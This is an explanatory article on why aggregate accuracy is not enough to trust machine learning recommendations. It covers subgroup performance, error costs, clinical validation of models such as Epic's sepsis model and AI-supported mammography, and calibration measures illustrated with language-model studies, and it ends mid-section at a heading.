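# Evaluation criteria beyond aggregate accuracy for trusting machine learning recommendations

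## What an accuracy figure measures and what a user needs to know

A machine learning model is a program that people build by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Developers train a model to read skin photographs by collecting thousands of photographs with the correct diagnosis attached, then adjusting the program's internal numbers until its outputs closely match those diagnoses. The trained model can take a new photograph and return "benign", "malignant" or a probability such as 0.3. A recommendation is an output that somebody could act on, such as a diagnosis, an image label, a chatbot's answer, or a software change proposed by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in several steps).

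### How developers test a model

A model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones. Developers therefore keep some labelled cases out of training and test the model on them. This held-out test set stands in for the cases the model will be used on later. Accuracy is the share of test cases the model gets right, so 900 correct answers out of 1,000 is an accuracy of 90%. It is an aggregate metric, a single number that summarises performance over many cases.

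Another common aggregate metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill person a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then have a predicted probability below any sensible threshold for surgery.

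Both numbers are estimates, and they are less precise when the test set is small. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) illustrates this with an accuracy of 95%. If the model got 38 of 40 cases right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 83.5% to 98.6%. If it got 3,800 of 4,000 right, the interval narrows to between 94.3% and 95.6%. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of average accuracy, but it doesn't show which future cases the model will get wrong.

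The estimate also holds only for cases like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and those it is used on. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones. Shift also occurs when a disease becomes more common, or when the same findings come to indicate something different. Researchers guard against it with external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from other places, times or populations.

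A model's performance can drop sharply on new data. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition to detect early cancerous growths in the gullet. One team's model averaged an AUROC of 0.946 in the team's own tests on held-back parts of the training data, but reached 0.771 on a separate set of images.

### From a thousand cases to one

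If the test set was large and the data have not shifted, an accuracy figure of 90% means that the model is right in about 90% of cases like those tested. A user, however, must decide whether to act on the recommendation for one particular case. If the user knows only that this case came from the same source as the test cases, 90% is a fair estimate of the chance that the recommendation is right, but users usually know more about the case than that.

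Suppose two models each diagnose the same 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have a common form of a disease and 100 have a rare form.

| | Common form (900 patients) | Rare form (100 patients) | All patients (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 810 right (90%) | 90 right (90%) | 900 right (90%) |
| Model B | 855 right (95%) | 45 right (45%) | 900 right (90%) |

Although the two models have the same accuracy, a patient with signs of the rare form has good reason to act on a diagnosis from Model A but not on one from Model B, which is wrong more often than right for patients like her. If there were only two possible diagnoses, she would do slightly better by assuming the opposite of Model B's answer. A patient with the common form is a little better off with Model B.

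The equal scores also depend on the mix of patients. At a specialist hospital where half the patients have the rare form, Model A would still be right 90% of the time and Model B only 70%, even if neither model had changed.

Reporting accuracy for each group would help, but only up to a point. The same patient also belongs to an age group, attends a particular hospital and had her scan on a particular machine, and the model's accuracy may differ with each of these. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain that a person belongs to endlessly many groups and that her estimated risk changes with the group chosen, which they call the reference class problem. Narrower groups also contain fewer test cases, and a group that matched the patient in every respect would contain only her. Even with 100 rare cases, the 95% interval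 around Model B's 45% runs from about 36% to 55%. With ten cases, the figure would be nearly useless.

### Trusting a model and trusting a prediction

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish between trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once it is in use, and trusting a prediction, which means believing it enough to act on it. A hospital considering buying a diagnostic system has to decide whether to trust the model. It probably makes this decision once, and it can reasonably look at averages because the system will be used on thousands of patients. A doctor treating one of those patients has to decide whether to trust the prediction for that patient.

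High accuracy does not guarantee that either kind of trust is sound. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out posts. When they examined individual predictions, they found that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them in the atheism group. Such a word is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the classifier was meant to learn. Testing on held-out posts from the same collection could not expose the problem because the cue worked there too.

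A model with low overall accuracy can still be useful to someone who knows where it tends to be right. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine two models that are each right half the time on a yes-or-no task. One guesses at random. The other has a consistent bias that makes it right more often for some kinds of case than for others. A credit-scoring model, for example, might do well on certain groups of loan applicants and badly on the rest. Someone who knows which groups those are can sensibly act on some of its scores, even though it is no more accurate overall than random guessing. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, which an accuracy figure does not contain.

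### Errors that differ in cost

Accuracy has a further limitation, which would remain even if a model did equally well in every group. It counts all errors alike.

Suppose that 2% of people have a certain illness. A rule that labels everyone healthy is 98% accurate but useless, because it finds none of the ill people. Nobody learns anything from its output either, because a person's chance of being ill is 2% both before and after they receive the label.

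The arithmetic behind this is short. Call the share of ill people whom a model flags its sensitivity, and the share of healthy people whom it clears its specificity. Then

accuracy = (share ill × sensitivity) + (share healthy × specificity).

The rule that labels everyone healthy has an accuracy of (0.02 × 0) + (0.98 × 1) = 0.98. When few people are ill, accuracy depends mostly on the second term.

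Choosing by accuracy can favour a rule that labels everyone healthy over a useful screening model. Baygin and colleagues construct an example with 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. Labelling everyone healthy is 99.0% accurate but misses all 100. A screening model that finds 80 of them and raises 495 false alarms is 94.9% accurate.

Whether the screening model is worth using depends on how harmful each kind of error is. It spares 80 people a missed illness but causes 495 false alarms, so it is worth using if a missed illness is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Many illnesses easily meet that condition. Van Calster and colleagues note that when ovarian cancer is suspected, doctors often recommend advanced surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%. That threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer. Such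 a ratio comes from a judgement about surgery and cancer, so it cannot be derived from an accuracy figure.

In the same constructed case, the model is 94.9% accurate overall, but how far a user can rely on its answer depends on which answer it gives. Of the 575 people it flags, 80 are ill, or about 14%, so a person who is flagged is probably healthy and should have a further test before anyone considers treatment. Of the 9,425 it clears, 20 are ill, or about 0.2%, so a person who is cleared can be fairly confident in the result.

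In the gullet competition, one team reported an accuracy of 97.25% on images it had kept out of training, but its model missed about a third of the images that showed abnormal growth. Jaspers and colleagues say the accuracy was high largely because most of the images were normal. About 95% of the images released for training were normal, so labelling every image normal would have been about 95% accurate on a similar mix.

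### Trust a system merits and trust people feel

What users actually believe about a system can differ from what they have good reason to believe. Jacovi and Miller treat trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system, its ability to do what the user is relying on it to do. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it. In their example, a user trusts a model because its interface looks professional. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because companies with large budgets tend to produce both, but this user would go on trusting the model if somebody secretly made its predictions worse. This suggests testing whether trust is warranted by measuring it before and after changing the model's quality. The part of users' trust that changes with the quality is warranted.

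Trust depends on more than the system itself. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which people's expertise and personality predicted how much they trusted AI. How much people trust a system may therefore not match how trustworthy it is.

Studies of medical advice suggest that people's trust in advice is only loosely related to its quality. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) had four physicians rate the accuracy of a language model's answers to health questions, then showed lay readers those answers and others written by doctors. Readers rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow them. Readers were somewhat more discerning in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), in which 115 participants rated 15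 short chatbot exchanges. Wrong advice lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale, but between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the exchange, still accepted it as accurate.

The two results differ less than they appear to. Shekar and colleagues counted an answer as low-accuracy if most of the physicians' ratings were "maybe" or worse, so some of the faults may have been hard for anyone to spot. Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was wrong themselves, without a clinician's check, and they asked about imagined situations. Neither study supports treating a user's confidence in an answer as a reliable sign of its accuracy.

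Merited trust is also limited in what it can do for a user. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. That path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about the path's length, but the hiker also needed to know whether to take the shorter path, look for shelter or turn back. Before people can judge whether a recommendation is correct, they have to decide what it is supposed to be correct about.

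### Four views of what justifies acting

Researchers disagree about what gives a user good grounds to act on a single recommendation. Barreñada and colleagues argue that thorough validation is enough for medical prediction models, because a proven benefit across a population justifies using a model even when its risk estimates for individual patients are highly uncertain. A second view is that each recommendation needs a reliable probability, so that about 80% of the cases a model gives an 80% probability turn out as predicted. A third is that each recommendation needs reasons a person can judge. For example, a doctor can see which symptoms led a model to predict flu and then decide whether to believe it. A fourth is that each recommendation needs its own check before anyone acts on it, because models that look alike on aggregate metrics can still give unstable predictions for a single person,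 as *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports.

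## The view that thorough validation is enough

Supporters of thorough validation hold that a doctor may rely on a model's recommendation if researchers have tested the model well enough, even when nobody can explain how it reached that recommendation. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. As he states it, a model's meeting the standards that medicine applies to the safety and reliability of drugs and devices is sufficient to justify a clinician in using its output. On the opposing view, the clinician must also receive an explanation of the output. The dispute mostly concerns "black boxes", models with so many internal numbers that a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about why an input led to an output.

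### The comparison with drugs

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a well-known case for validation in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). Their central comparison, which the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes in *The AI/ML Wars*, is with acetaminophen (paracetamol). Researchers have competing explanations of how it relieves pain, yet doctors know that it is safe and effective because numerous randomised controlled trials have shown it. Researchers in such trials assign treatments at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and a clear difference in their later health is probably due to the treatment.

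Ghassemi and her co-authors want the same kind of evidence for AI. They ask for tests, in as many different populations as possible, that show that patients' health improves and that marginalised groups do not suffer disproportionately. This is much more demanding than good accuracy. They also object that explanation methods come with no performance guarantees and that researchers rarely test them.

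Some philosophers extend the comparison from one drug to medicine as a whole. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and psychiatrists still do not agree on why lithium stabilizes mood. Knowledge of disease is much patchier than the physics that lets a structural engineer explain why a bridge will stand, so the evidence that a treatment works is often better than any theory of why.

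Convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. Researchers had reason to hope that high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped a large trial early because people taking the supplements developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than people not taking them.

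The same philosophers point out that doctors' own reasoning is often hard to inspect. Doctors adjust treatments for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that no trial has tested, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Demanding explanations can also cause deaths if the explainable model is less accurate. If an opaque model finds 80 of every 100 cancers and an explainable one finds 75, with equal numbers of false alarms, a hospital that chooses the explainable model misses five more. However, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) note in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that simple models sometimes match complex ones in accuracy.

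Models differ from drugs in ways that weaken the comparison. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, observe that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many models change as they receive new data. Even an unchanged model can become unreliable. In their example, a model learns that patients from a district with a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers, and it correctly uses the address to settle doubtful scans. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may then overstate the severity of cancers there, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. Those patients are hard to identify, because once a tumour has been removed, nobody can tell whether it would have been harmless. Véliz and colleagues conclude that only a randomised trial would reveal the overtreatment. The example therefore supports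 repeating validation rather than treating a single good result as permanent.

Cinà and colleagues question the comparison to drugs. A diagnostic model may be more like an X-ray machine than a pill. Hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines and expect them to know something about how the machines work, because the machines can fail in ways that an operator needs to control.

### Reliability as a reason to believe an output

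The drug comparison shows that doctors accept treatments they cannot explain, but not why a good record should justify believing one new output. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with a version of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People with good eyesight, for example, can justifiably believe what they see without knowing how the eye works.

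Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. In their view, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Under the formal definition, which Durán developed earlier with Nico Formanek for computer simulations, a reliable program's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable program that happened to do well at first. The definition compares these two probabilities but sets no minimum for either, so users still have to decide how reliable a program must be for their purpose.

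Since nobody can observe reliability directly, Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence for it:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or is a by-product of some simplification in it
- the record of earlier successes and failures in building and using such programs
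- the judgement of experts in the field.

They stress that a system's reliability depends on where it is used. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, and at a hospital in Copenhagen.

They also argue that explanations cannot replace this evidence. Suppose one program calls a mole a melanoma, and a second program displays the mole's size, shape and colour as the first program's reasons. The doctor cannot tell from the display whether it matches what the first program did, and the second program may be just as hard to inspect, so the doctor has to ask how reliable the second program is. This argument works against post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the fact, but it has much less force against a model simple enough for a doctor to work through by hand.

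Durán and Jongsma say their account does not require transparency, but they later call it necessary for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues ask them to clarify which they mean.

They also do not fully accept the Validation View as Holm states it, because they think reliability justifies a belief without settling what to do. A model might correctly estimate that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the model's estimate, and further validation would not resolve their disagreement.

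### Testing in stages: the Epic sepsis model

How far these arguments apply depends on how thoroughly the model was tested. Validation usually starts with an internal test on held-out cases, followed by external validation, which can reveal that a model relies on one hospital's practices or equipment.

In a prospective test, researchers run the finished model on new patients as they arrive, so the model has only the information available at that moment, with any gaps and delays in the hospital's records. A randomised trial compares patients whose clinicians use the model with patients whose clinicians do not. Only this comparison shows directly whether using the model improves patients' health, because an accurate warning does no good if staff ignore it or the doctor has already acted.

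Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hospitals began adopting it before outsiders had tested it, and hundreds came to use it.

Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), a University of Michigan team tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and obtained an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

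Much of the gap may come from what each side counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the doctor learns little from a score that rises afterwards.

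One external test would not have been enough either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external validations of the same model ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that read only the best validation would have expected strong performance, even though the model performed slightly worse than chance in the worst one.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran in the background on the same patients.

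The new model is clearly better, but its results still need careful reading. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. This required a score of 14 out of 100 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold copied from one hospital to another could miss many more cases or overwhelm staff with alerts. Between 13% and 26% of patients who crossed the threshold during their stay had sepsis, but only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above it preceded sepsis within four hours.

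The test also left out some of the earliest cases. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's recommendation to exclude visits in which the patient met the criteria for sepsis within an hour and had no blood count yet. These visits made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Because the study had no randomised comparison group, it does not show whether the alerts improved patients' health.

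Readers can see these limits because Wong and colleagues reported them, following TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist from 2024 for studies that develop or test prediction models. Researchers using the checklist are expected to state where and when they collected their data, which patients were eligible, how they defined the outcome and how they handled missing values. They are also expected to report performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. The checklist sets no minimum performance, so a full and honest report on a poor model would satisfy it.

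By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. Published validation had not been enough to end the use of the weaker model.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

Few medical AI systems have been tested in a large randomised trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the evidence of benefit is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy.

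*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In the other group, software sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

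The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. Some are cancers the screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

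Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. Gommers and colleagues set out to show only that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the upper end of the interval is just within that limit.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening in the same trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With AI, screening found 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 80.5%. If the interval rate had stayed at the control group's 1.76, the figure would still have been about 78%. Most of the increase therefore reflects extra cancers found at screening, and it benefits women only to the extent that finding those cancers early helps them. The European panel thinks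 it probably does, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel also reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

This is good evidence for a screening programme considering the same arrangement. However, the trial tested radiologists working with the software under a particular rule for assigning second readers, so it does not show how well the software would do alone or with staff who used it differently.

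### When to overrule a validated model

A radiologist who disagrees with the software about one mammogram gets little help from the trial's averages. They show that using the software works well overall, but they do not identify the cases in which she should overrule it. A model can also do badly for some groups of patients even when its average performance is good.

Defenders of validation reply that clinicians cannot reliably identify those cases either. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and is right 90% of the time. A clinician who overrules it is right exactly when the model is wrong, so overruling reduces the number of errors only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks. She must therefore find cases in which errors are more than five times as common as usual, which is hard. Finding cases worth overruling is easier when a missed illness is much worse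 than a false alarm, because even a small chance of illness may then justify overruling an all-clear.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians are poor at this. The University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* describes research by Ghassemi in which experts rated advice lower when they believed it came from AI, yet the advice influenced their decisions as much as it did novices'. However, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made radiologists more likely to overrule wrong predictions.

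Even if clinicians are poor judges of when to overrule a model, that does not mean they should always follow it. Ghassemi herself says that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs. Researchers can also validate a rule for overruling by randomly assigning some clinicians to follow a model in every case and others to depart from it under stated conditions, then comparing how the patients fare. The Swedish trial similarly tested a rule for deciding which mammograms needed a second reader.

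Holm raises a different difficulty, about the patient's part in the decision. He considers an opaque model that recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the model is accurate and list the side effects, but cannot say why the model ranks this treatment above the others. Holm accepts that validation alone may justify deferring to a model in some cases, but he thinks it is not enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together, because the patient needs reasons she can weigh against her own values.

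A patient can get some of the information she needs without knowing how the model works internally. If it ranks treatments by expected survival, its developers can say so, and she can discount the ranking if she cares more about avoiding major surgery. Durán and Jongsma suggest that such systems should offer several suitable treatments, and that doctors or the system should supply the risks and side effects of each. She still would not know which of her test results counted in favour of an operation, and on Holm's account she may need to know that too.

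### Explanation as a guard against loss of control

Cinà and colleagues accept that rigorous testing is essential and that explanations cannot replace it, but they deny that anyone has to choose between the two. They worry that health services can deploy AI very quickly and to very large numbers of people. If clinicians cannot question a system, they may end up merely carrying out procedures that others have proved effective, and rigorous validation alone does nothing to prevent this.

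Cinà and colleagues also note that trials are slow and expensive, that their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and that their results can soon be out of date. Explanations could help developers discard a medically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Once a model is in use, they could help clinicians notice faults that testing missed. For example, if an explanation shows that the model treated a blood result as harmless, a doctor who finds that result worrying can distrust the prediction and report the problem. The researchers expect this to work better with patient records, where each entry has a clear meaning, than with images, where a highlighted patch does not show what the model recognised in it.

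Ghassemi agrees with part of this, since she recommends using explanations to audit and monitor models for flaws and bias. She disagrees with Cinà and colleagues about explanations for a doctor deciding about an individual patient, because she expects them to make the doctor too trusting. How much control humans keep in practice also depends on what the system may do without a doctor's approval. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but no equally strong case against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

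## The view that each recommendation needs a reliable probability

Validation shows how often a system is right over many cases, but a user deciding about one case would rather know how likely this recommendation is to be right. On the view that every recommendation needs a reliable probability, a user who knows the chance of error can decide whether to act by weighing it against the consequences, even if she knows nothing about how the model works.

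Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two language models that are each right 90% of the time. One is less confident in the answers it gets wrong, so its users know which answers to check. The other model's mistakes look like its correct answers, so its users must either check everything or accept one error in ten.

### When acting is worth the risk

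The probability at which acting becomes worthwhile depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a patient has cancer, a the cost of operating on someone who does not have it, and b the cost of failing to operate on someone who does. Operating has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and not operating has an expected cost of pb. Operating is the better choice when (1 − p)a is less than pb, which rearranges to

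p > a / (a + b).

The probability threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the losses. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of carrying an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and getting wet without one is a loss of 0.9, it is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. The 10% threshold for ovarian cancer surgery implies the same nine-to-one ratio.

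The rule also applies to a chatbot's answers. If a nurse asks for a drug dose, and following a wrong answer would be 19 times as bad as rejecting a correct one and looking the dose up, the nurse should follow the answer only if it has more than a 95% chance of being right.

Developers can supply the probability and let each user judge how bad each kind of error would be, so people with different priorities, like the doctors who disagreed about antibiotics for a premature baby, can use the same model.

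The rule leads to bad decisions if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 12% probability of cancer, but only 4% of them have it. A surgeon who operates at 10% or above would operate on all of them. She would perform 24 unnecessary operations for each patient with cancer, although she meant to accept at most nine.

### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives case x, and y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under Gopalan and Hu's definition, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

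E[y | p(x) = v] = v.

The left-hand side is the average outcome among all cases with output v. When the equation holds, it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain. For a model that answers questions, y is 1 when the answer is right and v is the model's confidence in it.

The decision rule needs this property. As Gopalan and Hu explain, a user whose only information is a calibrated forecast does best by treating it as the true probability, so she still carries the umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 10%.

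Real models are never perfectly calibrated, and researchers most often measure the shortfall by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the cases into bands by stated probability, such as 50–59% and 60–69%. In each band they take the gap between the average stated probability and the share of cases in which the event happened. They then average the gaps, with larger bands counting for more:

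ECE = sum over bands of (cases in band / all cases) × |average stated probability − observed share|.

The best possible ECE is zero. ECE depends on where the bands begin and end, but calculating it without bands makes it unstable. For example, a forecaster who says 50% every day in a place where half the days are wet has an ECE of 0. If her forecasts were a thousandth of a percentage point higher on the days that turn out wet, and lower by the same amount on the dry days, no user would notice the change. But every day with the higher forecast would be wet and every day with the lower one would be dry, so her ECE without bands would jump to about 0.5.

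The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, and lower is better. If the true probability of an event is q, a stated probability of p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so stating the true probability gives the lowest expected score. That score equals q(1 − q), which is high when events are unpredictable. For tosses of a fair coin, it is 0.25.

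Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose it rains on 40 of 100 days. One forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain every day. Another gives 70% on 50 of the days, of which 35 are wet, and 10% on the other 50, of which five are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but only the second forecaster helps anyone choose a day for a picnic. Her Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.24 for the first forecaster (lower is better).

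The constant forecast lacks discrimination. Its AUROC is 0.5, because ties count as half, while the varied forecast's is 0.81. For a model that answers questions, AUROC compares its confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones.

### Forecasts about 87 open conjectures

A study of research mathematics shows how far the measures can diverge. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They asked it to choose problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. The model then spent about three weeks working on them. Khaitan and colleagues removed eight problems that had already been solved before the forecasts and five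 that were badly stated.

The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs. Its average stated probability was 0.617, which implied about 54 successes.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
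| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Multiplying each gap by the number of problems in its band and adding the results gives about 44.6. Dividing that by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. Because the model was overconfident in every band, the ECE equals its average forecast minus its success rate, apart from rounding.

The Brier score was 0.351. A forecast of 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and a forecast equal to the actual success rate of 10.3% would have scored 0.093.

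The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714, because the nine problems the model solved tended to have higher forecasts than the rest. It solved four (24%) of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75, and five (7%) of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose those with the highest forecasts, but would have been wrong to expect to solve most of them.

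Scores can rank cases well and still be inaccurate as probabilities, because rescaling them leaves the AUROC unchanged. Dividing every forecast in the study by six would lower the average forecast to the actual success rate and, with the problems grouped as in the table, cut the ECE to about 0.065. But nobody could have known in advance to divide by six, and the right divisor for another field or a newer model could be quite different.

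With only nine successes, the AUROC is imprecise. Several of the solved problems were also solved by the same argument, so they are not independent evidence. Choosing problems by their estimated chances probably added to the overconfidence, since it tends to pick those whose chances the model overestimated. It also left the study with no forecasts below 50%. Still, selection is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often reduced a problem to a plausible simpler one and then could not finish the proof, as happened with its only 90% forecast.

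### Accepting only the confident answers

In selective prediction, an answer is accepted only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and a person or another system handles the rest. Raising the threshold usually makes the accepted answers more accurate but reduces coverage, the share of answers accepted.

*GLiDE* (2026) describes a model that chooses among given options and answers 81.5% of test questions correctly. The 56% of its answers with confidence above 0.9 are right 97.4% of the time. The other 44% are therefore right only about 61% of the time, so whoever takes over those cases gets a much harder set of questions than the full test.

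Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, found that better calibration does not necessarily allow a user to accept more answers. They compared two systems on 1,373 medical examination questions. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, produces no text and only assigns probabilities to options that the user supplies. GPT-6 Sol, from OpenAI, is a language model that writes its probabilities as part of its answer.

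| | Jev | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| ECE | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| AUROC | 0.845 | 0.801 |
| Share of answers with probability of at least 0.9 | 52.9% | 93.2% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 93.4% | 85.9% |
| Accuracy of roughly the most confident half | 93.9% | 94.2% |

A user who took both models' probabilities at face value and accepted answers at 0.9 or above would be right more often with Jev. A user with labelled cases of her own could do as well with GPT-6 Sol as with Jev by setting a stricter threshold and accepting about half of GPT-6 Sol's answers, because GPT-6 Sol is more accurate overall and ranks its answers well enough. Calibration therefore matters most to people who have no labelled cases and must choose a threshold based only on the consequences of accepting or rejecting an answer.

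No threshold helps much when a model's probabilities rank its answers poorly. On 915 difficult diagnostic cases, Jev's AUROC was only 0.645, against 0.768 for GPT-6 Sol. Jev's probability was at least 0.9 in 17% of cases, and about one in four of those answers was wrong. The two models' ECEs across all 915 cases were similar, at 0.105 and 0.084, so a buyer who compared only calibration would have missed the difference in ranking.

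Both models also did badly on questions with no proper answer. The correct choice for 162 of the examination questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", which Jev chose for 10.5% of them and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6%. Some were about an organ that does not exist. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho had not warned either model that some questions might be unanswerable, and they did not test whether low probabilities would have identified these questions.

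### How well calibrated language models are

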